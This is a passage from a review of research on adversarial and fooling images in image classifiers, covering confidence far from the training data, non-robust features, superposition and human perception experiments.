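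The nearly black images from *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) are an even clearer case, because they lie close to the origin of the ray, an all-black picture, whereas the theorem is about inputs far along the ray. ResNet-50, a ReLU network of the kind the theorem covers, still has a median confidence of 98.0% in these images.

For images within the range of valid pixel values, a better explanation is that the range is wide enough to allow large changes in score. In the earlier linear example, changing each value by 8/255 shifted a score by 0.96. Without a perturbation bound, someone starting from plain grey can change each value by half the range, which shifts the score by about 15. A gap of 15 between the scores of two classes gives a confidence above 99.9999%. Noise spread evenly over the range would typically shift the score by only about 0.16.

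Real networks show the same contrast between random and optimised noise. Hein and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on blurred noise within the image range, and average confidence was 46% for MNIST and 83% for CIFAR-10. When they altered each pixel value by up to 0.3 to maximise confidence, the average rose to 100.0% on all four datasets, though the results still looked nothing like digits or photographs. Training on noise lowers these figures, but multiplying the input by some factor still raised every retrained network's confidence to 99.9%.

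### Many unfamiliar inputs lower confidence

The 46% for MNIST is far above the 10% of an even spread but far below the network's 99% average on real digits. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found such a drop across eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant, the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training labels, or 10% per class for CIFAR-10.

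Kang and colleagues traced the drift toward a constant output to the network's later layers. The weights of a trained layer respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of familiar pictures lie largely along them. The features of a rotated or noisy picture lie less along them, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network. The remaining signal comes mostly from the offsets, which don't depend on the input. When they calculated the output from the offsets alone, it closely matched the constant.

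This doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues limits inputs to a length of 1, whereas the theorem lets the length grow until it outweighs any such shrinkage. Kang and colleagues' experiments also average over whole datasets, whereas a fooling image is an individual input found by searching. They report adversarial inputs as an exception to the drift. A classifier can therefore have low average confidence on noisy pictures and still be nearly certain about some of them, but the low average does rule out the view that confidence rises steadily with distance from the data.

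### What changes in transformers

Most transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of features and divides the result by its standard deviation, so multiplying the features by 10 has almost no effect on what the next layer receives. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that this keeps the scores bounded, so confidence can't approach 1 simply because the input grows. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, doesn't do this, because it divides by a standard deviation measured on the training data, however large the new input is.

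The position of the normalisation matters. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that layer normalisation inside a transformer's blocks does not bound the output, because residual connections carry the input around each block and add it back unnormalised. A normalisation just before the output layer does. If $z$ is the list of $d$ features at that point, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the layer's learned scales and offsets, then

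$$\|\mathrm{LN}(z)\|_2 \le \|\gamma\|_\infty \sqrt{d} + \|\beta\|_2$$

for every possible input. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to continue polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. On polynomials with larger coefficients, the predictions levelled off at fixed values instead of following the curve.

In theory, a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network without residual connections is enough to bound the network's average output, however far the input is from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves this for infinitely wide networks that predict a number and are trained until they converge. The average is over random starting parameters, and without the normalisation, some training sets make it grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training selects the parameters. The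 paper also shows that some parameter settings fit the training data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs.

A classifier with bounded scores can still be highly confident. If one of 1,000 classes leads each of the others by 11.5, softmax gives it 99%. A classifier needs leads of about that size to be 99% confident in an ordinary photograph, so a bound that allows them on photographs also allows them on static. ViT-B/16 is a transformer whose final layer normalisation bounds its scores, yet the search by Gupta and colleagues succeeded for all 1,000 classes, with a median confidence of 99.6%.

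### Architectures with a guarantee

Standard training keeps a single best estimate of the parameters. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes overconfidence far from the data primarily to ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate. A Bayesian network instead averages the predictions of many plausible parameter settings, and these predictions disagree more as the input grows in magnitude.

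For two classes, the resulting confidence depends on the score divided by a measure of its uncertainty. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, explains why this is only a partial fix. Both quantities grow in proportion to the scaling factor, so their ratio approaches a constant. Confidence far from the data therefore stays below 100% but does not necessarily approach 50%. It does so only if the uncertainty grows faster than the score, so the paper adds infinitely many features to the network. Rashid and colleagues object that this method targets only distant inputs and treats unfamiliar inputs near the data as an afterthought.

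*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proposes a joint classifier whose confidence provably decreases as an input moves away from all the training data. The paper also gives a separate guarantee, an upper limit on confidence in small neighbourhoods around particular out-of-distribution inputs.

Rashid and colleagues' own design, PreLoad, adds an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary class has a score that is linear in the network's last features $G(x)$. The extra class uses their squares, with weights that must all be positive:

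$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1}^\top G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_{K+1} > 0.$$

When the features of a ReLU network grow along a ray, the extra class's squared score eventually exceeds every linear score, so the network chooses that class. An ordinary "none" class also has a linear score, so far from the training data another class can score higher, even if the network has learned to reject the outside images used in training.

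The researchers tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000. They set each detector to accept 95% of the familiar test images, then measured how much of the noise it accepted. A standard CIFAR-10 network accepted all of it. A network with an ordinary "none" class accepted 20% on average, with wide variation between runs, and PreLoad accepted none of the noise.

PreLoad needs a supply of outside images for training, 300,000 in these experiments. On test inputs within the image range, which included other datasets and noise, the guarantee made little difference:

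| Training data | Outside inputs accepted, ordinary "none" class | Outside inputs accepted, PreLoad |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.5% | 25.9% |

The theorem behind PreLoad guarantees that the extra class eventually outscores the ordinary classes, but possibly only beyond the range of valid images. Suppose that, for features of size $s$, an ordinary class scores $5s$ and the extra class scores $0.01s^2$. The extra class scores higher only when $s$ exceeds 500. If no valid image produces features that large, the guarantee doesn't apply to images, and the classifier's behaviour on them depends on which outside images it was trained on.

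## Whether the patterns contain real evidence for the class

High confidence far from the training data doesn't explain why a network labels one patch of static "frog" and another "truck". The search may have exploited quirks of a single network that came from its random starting parameters or its particular training pictures. Or the static may contain a signal that predicts the class in real photographs but that people don't use. Nguyen and colleagues' transfer tests are consistent with both explanations, since two networks often gave an evolved pattern the same label, but much less often if their designs differed.

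### Signals that predict a class but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for real signals. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class:

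$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose one measurement of a picture is 0.5 for every cat and −0.5 for every dog, and another, perhaps of a faint texture, is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. Either one identifies the animal perfectly. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.02, the first hardly changes but the second changes sign. After scaling, both have a correlation of 1 with the class, and the attack reduces the first to 0.96 and the second to −1. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor the first measurement over the second. Ilyas and colleagues call the second kind of measurement a useful, non-robust feature.

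### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether such features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations matched the labels. They perturbed each training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture with that label. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

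In one version, each picture's wrong label was random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, such as the next class on the list, so every picture labelled "deer" showed a cat perturbed towards "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would label real cats "deer" and get almost every test picture wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
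| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards fixed classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The new networks were trained only on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of the target class.

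The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the effect, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). A more recent replication, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), reached 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

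### Two objections to the experiment

In the version with random targets, a network can still learn from robust measurements. Suppose one such measurement is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Choosing labels at random removes the measurement's correlation with the label, but the attack then pushes it 0.1 towards the target class, so it again predicts the label slightly.

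*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-target pictures, the classifier labelled 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features explain about a quarter of the accuracy above guessing. Goh considers his estimate a minimum. On the fixed-target pictures, the same method scored 6.81%, which is below guessing. Although the 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-target pictures is lower than the 63.3%, it is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

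Another commenter, Eric Wallace, pointed out that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the new network might be picking up what the first had learned. He showed that networks can also reach useful accuracy after training on another network's errors, or on its answers to pictures from an unrelated dataset. Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that knowledge passes from one network to the other. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on that label will learn the same association. But the association improves accuracy on real photographs only if photographs of frogs do tend to have green backgrounds.

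This reply seems right but incomplete. The signals must be predictive, or the second network would fail the test. But Wallace's experiments show that networks can also learn from apparently wrong labels without adversarial perturbations.

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can avoid the useful signals. He trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design as the target network $f$. His attack looks for a small change that makes $f$ choose the wrong class $t$ while the other ten still choose the correct class $y$, by minimising

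$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

It succeeded on the target network about 99% of the time. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The last column below gives the share of test pictures labeled as the next class, as happens when a network has learned from the visible object.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfer to a fresh network | Correct label after training on the images | Next class's label |
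|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transfer, and a network trained on images containing them learns from the visible objects rather than the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that his result strengthens the link between transfer and such features. They also say that networks trained on their own fixed-target set follow the perturbation more than the object. Nakkiran's figures for the usual attack show the same preference under $\ell_2$ but not under $\ell_\infty$, so the preference depends on the attack.

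A classifier can become vulnerable to adversarial examples just by fitting accidents in its training data. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse nearly every answer. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Tanay and Griffin had earlier found the same kind of overfitting in linear classifiers.

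Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is under an ordinary attack. They trained four more copies of the target network from different random starts and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output. They divided that change by the usual difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond to the altered picture as they would to a real picture of the other class. A score near 0 means the perturbation works only on the target network, which they call an adversarial bug.

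| Bound | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1, ordinary ResNet-50 | Same, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual bound of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network changes something that the other copies also respond to. Accidents matter more at smaller bounds, and on the robust network they still account for over a third of the successes at 8/255. Accidents are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made a set of perturbations that didn't transfer, then applied the flips, crops and colour changes used in training. The target network returned to the correct label for about 86% of these pictures, while ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

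Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's parameters change slightly, reduced the share of accidents at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. The size of the change needed to alter the shared signals stayed at about 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained network. Better training can therefore remove many of the accidents without making the network less dependent on fragile signals.

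### Predictive in the dataset

Classifiers also use meaningless-looking signals in unperturbed pictures. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that CIFAR-10 networks make confident predictions with 95% of a picture masked, even though people can see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. The paper calls such signals "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark" because classifiers can reach high accuracy on test pictures using them alone.

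Saying that pixels predict a class among photographs is a narrower claim than saying that they are evidence of the object. Blue pixels along the border may predict a ship because photographers usually take pictures of ships at sea. The prediction holds for photographs collected in the same way, but may fail for a ship in dry dock. It fails completely for an image that a search has filled with blue pixels, because the search put them there without any ship. So even if a fooling image contains a signal that predicts "starfish" perfectly among photographs, the labelling oracle is still right to answer "none of these".

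The fragile signals cause errors on some ordinary photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140, or 4.3%. Removing fine detail from these 2,140 photographs let the ordinary network label up to 31.8% of them correctly. Some improvement would be expected from the selection alone, since the ordinary network's accuracy on these photographs started at zero and could only rise.

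The effect of the misleading detail also depends on its surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues moved it onto other photographs, the classifier gave them the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group but added nearly as many new ones. The errors therefore can't come from a fixed set of bad photographs.

Usefulness may also depend on the task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then added a simple classifier and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on the original pictures. In the worst case among the four methods,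 robust features retained 79% of the accuracy and non-robust features 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This is compatible with the 2019 result, which concerned only labelled training, but it counts against treating non-robust features as general descriptions of what a picture shows.

Some of the patterns may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by how an instrument processes the world, such as lens flare in photographs. Artefacts can mislead and still be informative. The pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know why may think the horn has changed. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is moving. Whether a classifier should rely on an artefact depends on what the classifier is for and whether engineers know where the artefact comes from.

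Whether the patterns contain real evidence for the class has to be settled separately for each kind of signal. In a further comment that Engstrom and colleagues summarise, Goh describes "contaminated" features, which are fragile only because a useless component is mixed into a useful one. Removing the useless component loses nothing. He also constructed "ensembles", which may themselves be both useful and fragile, so discarding them could reduce accuracy.

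### The same search on two networks

A picture that matches a photograph inside one network may look like the photograph or like static, depending on the network. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph $x$ and an unrelated picture, and changed the second picture by gradient steps until the network's last-layer features $g$ nearly matched:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

With an ordinary network, the result $x_r$ still tended to look like the unrelated picture, but the features of $x$ became visible in it when the network was adversarially trained. Li and colleagues ran the same search from random noise. The adversarially trained network produced images with recognisable content, while those from the ordinary network still looked like noise.

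The ordinary network therefore gives nearly the same features to a photograph and to a picture that people would never match with it. The search on the robust network has to change features that people also use, as do attacks on robust classifiers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found a similar difference in medical images. It used gradients to map which pixels most affected the predicted class in scans of organs, and the robust network's map followed the anatomy more closely than the ordinary network's.

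The pictures that look wrong still contain usable information. Crawford and colleagues matched pictures to photographs through an ordinary network, gave them the photographs' labels, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified 81.5% of real CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. A network trained on pictures matched through a robust network reached 84.5%. It was also somewhat robust, with 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, but its accuracy fell to 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

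Crawford and colleagues then repeated the matching with the network trained on the second set. The new pictures again resembled their starting points more than the photographs they matched. So a picture with a recognisable object can also contain fragile signals, and a network trained in the ordinary way will learn them.

### Features that share too few dimensions

Several recent explanations concern how a network stores its features. A layer with $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ features at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. When a network reads feature $j$ from the layer's values $h$, it gets

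$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 20 unrelated features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1. An ordinary picture might contain one or two of them, which does little. An attacker who turns on all 20 at strength 0.5 adds $20 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1$ to "frog", as much as if a real frog feature were fully present. The resulting picture would look like meaningless noise, since the 20 features have nothing else in common.

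*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features, but drew only tentative conclusions about how far this explains attacks in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis studied networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. They found that more of this packing, called superposition, made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced it. They couldn't control superposition in a real ResNet-18, but a tool for separating overlapping features detected about 351 active features in its last stage for attacked pictures, compared with 126 for unaltered ones.

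Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two theories more directly by training a small network on 100 artificial features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to pack together. However, the attack was several times larger than a weak feature can ever be, so this result nearly follows from the set-up.

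*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which each input lists the evidence for every class and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so the correct class could be recomputed after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps between features.

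When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. None of these attacks changed the correct class. A pattern can therefore fool many networks because they compress the same data in the same way, even if the pattern doesn't contain enough evidence to make the label right. This also limits what Crawford and colleagues' score can establish, since it would count an accident shared by all the copies as a signal in the data.

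It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary image classifiers. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between prediction and attack was 0.89 when Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 when they used ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different cause, the very high dimensionality of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. If that is correct, most of the set could be images that people wouldn't recognise, whether or not those images share any signal with photographs.

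## What people see in these images

Nguyen and colleagues judged for themselves that their evolved patterns were unrecognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed the same patterns and several other kinds of adversarial image to about 1,800 people online. They told most participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes with "surprising answers", and asked them to guess the label.

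In the easiest version, each of 48 CPPN patterns appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken from another pattern. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. One harder version paired AlexNet's label with its second choice, such as "bagel" with "pretzel" for a round golden blob. Another showed all 48 labels at once. A different group also saw all 48 labels but was asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to guess a machine's answer.

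Zhou and Firestone reversed the task for the directly encoded static. People saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and chose the best match from eight images of static that stayed on the screen. Other groups saw altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures, such as an orange that a network labelled as a power drill.

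### Two ways to count agreement

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance, and on how many images agreement was above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which a participant agreed with the network.

| Images and options | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
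|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2 labels | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Static, 8 images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits, 9 other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
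| Photographs with a noisy corner, 2 labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| Rendered objects, 2 labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

With 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once in 48 patterns, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, by this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label groups matched AlexNet on even half of the patterns.

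The high shares of participants who scored above chance are good evidence that the patterns contain something people can use, but the averages show that this is seldom enough to pick out the network's label from 48 options. Replacing "guess the machine's answer" with "What is this?" made almost no difference, probably because both versions required people to choose a label.

Agreement also varied widely between patterns. When people had to guess the machine's answer, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. At the other extreme, the pattern that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. For about three quarters of the patterns, the label that people chose most often was not AlexNet's.

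### Changing the options and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, each with 200 people. In the first, they offered four labels for each of ten of the patterns. When the three wrong labels came at random from the set of 48, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared visible features with the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the wrong labels for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". AlexNet had given "volcano" more than 99% confidence, even though its 1,000 classes included all three alternatives.

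The choice of pattern also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five patterns for each class, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. Selecting the patterns this way made a gap almost inevitable, but the results still show that people won't necessarily match a pattern with a class such as "penguin" just because a network is confident in that label.

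In one experiment, people choosing from ten labels agreed with the network on about 26% of the ImageNet images. Their agreement was close to chance on the images evolved to look like digits, and indistinguishable from chance on the directly encoded ones. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static by following the gradient from random pixels, and asked people which of three such images matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone's static may have been easier because many of those images contain a faint object near the centre.

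A pattern fitted to one network often fails on another, so the last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically with high confidence. People still chose the networks' label less often than chance when the alternatives shared features with the pattern. Any two networks agreed on a pattern more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks, so their answers weren't random.

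Offering labels for similar-looking things makes the test deliberately hard, and someone who chose the labels carefully could probably push agreement below chance for many genuine photographs of unusual objects. The 28.5% and the 74% both depend on which labels the researchers offered, so the first is no better than the second as a general measure of how well people understand these patterns.

### Resembling a bagel and being one

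Zhou and Firestone doubted that their participants had recognised the objects in the usual sense. They suggested that the patterns look like pinwheels and bagels in the way that a cloud can look like a dog, without anyone thinking it is one. They also suggested that a classifier cannot express the difference between looking like an object and being one, because it must always pick a label.

In both papers, participants also had to pick an answer from a list in every test of agreement, and none of the lists included "no object". A person who thinks "this is nothing, but it's more like a bagel than a pinwheel" gives the same answer as someone who sees a bagel. So even 74% agreement is compatible with an oracle that would answer "none of these" to nearly every pattern.

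### A photograph seen for a fifteenth of a second

Researchers usually assume that perturbing a photograph doesn't change how people label it. If the correct label is whatever people say, no image can fool them, so testing this assumption requires a more specific definition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took the original photograph's label as correct, reasoning that a person with unlimited time would still give that label to the perturbed version. They then tested whether people gave a different answer after a brief glimpse.

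"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" (2018) tested 38 people on photographs altered to fool ten neural networks at once. The networks' input was blurred to imitate the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of gaze. The alteration changed each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible but usually leaves the object clear. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut off further processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

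Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations turned upside down. The flipped noise changed the labels from two networks outside the original ten less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright noise changed them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

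In another condition, neither of the two answers offered was right. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class favoured by the perturbation more than half the time, which a loss of image quality alone can't explain.

Longer viewing removes much, but perhaps not all, of the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright noise and 8.9% with the flipped noise. The researchers suspect that such large perturbations sometimes cover details that distinguish the two animals.

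### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps per value, influenced people. Participants could look at two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. In one experiment, both versions might show the same omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Participants chose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, which looked more like the other class.

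This design rules out a general preference for the sharper or less distorted version, because the same pair got different answers depending on the question. Across all sizes of perturbation, the 389 participants agreed with the networks' choice 55% to 57% of the time. With a perturbation of 2 steps, they agreed 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images agreed 85.3% of the time.

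When people classified single images, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbation slightly changed how they compared two pictures, but the pictures' labels stayed the same, so the bias does not mean that anyone saw a cat in the omelette. With hundreds of participants, an experiment can detect a preference of 52%, but a label decided by majority vote would not change.

### Large changes guided by robust networks

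The effects are far larger when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. In the main comparisons, they kept each altered picture within a straight-line distance of 30 from the original. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't change people's answers.

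Perturbations at a distance of 30 had little effect on people when they came from an ordinary ResNet-50, but when they came from an adversarially trained one, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues designed the perturbations to make people see a particular new animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the new animal, within the same distance limit, had no such effect. The change had to be roughly twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a second network of the same kind.

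These changes are small compared with the distance between photographs but large by the standards of robustness benchmarks. A distance of 30, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20/255, which is five times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 and enough to draw parts of a new animal.

Gaziv and colleagues count every answer that differs from the original label as an error. But varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, whereas Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations worked mostly when people saw the image only briefly. A simpler explanation is that many of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures really had changed class, like the CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged deceptive. Tests with unlimited viewing time could settle whether they had.

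Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise. After a correction for careless answers, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, more often than when the images started from photographs. But the researchers note that the images for some animals often looked unconvincing. People also chose from a list of nine animals that had no "none" option.

### Pictures that divide the judges

People can also disagree when they are given the same picture, question and options. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate digits on the boundary between two classes, for example by making one network label an image 3 while another labelled it 7. After excluding careless participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. More than half of the images got mixed answers.

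Each image received only about six answers. Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. With six judges, one person choosing the other digit is enough to meet this standard, so an answer entered by mistake would count as a difference in perception.

Some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's other answers about 5 percentage points better than a network trained on the whole group's. Wei and colleagues then used these personal networks to make images that one member of a pair should read as one digit and the other member as a different digit. In tests on 18 people, the share of images that split a pair rose by only 3 points, but the share of those splits that went in the intended direction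 rose by 12.

Measuring how personal biases differ takes many answers from each person. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) collected 300 answers per person on pictures between a duck and a rabbit. The majority label from a panel of six people averages their biases together, and a different six may give a different majority.

Confidence ratings help identify the reliable answers. In a 2026 experiment on images that robust classifiers disagreed on, Reznik and colleagues asked people whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A person's answer matched the majority of the other nine judges about 86% of the time overall, and about 93% of the time when that person was certain. Including the person's own vote in the majority raises the match by about 2 percentage points across all the images, so the measured reliability of a small panel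 depends partly on whether that vote is counted.

### From answers to a verdict

The oracle in the formal definitions gives every image one verdict. To get that from a panel, someone has to choose the viewing time, the question, the options, the number of judges and a rule for combining their answers. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, supplies data on which to compare the rules. His attack starts from a photograph $x$ with label $y$ and keeps the classifier's answer correct while forcing the picture to move at least a set distance away:

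$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

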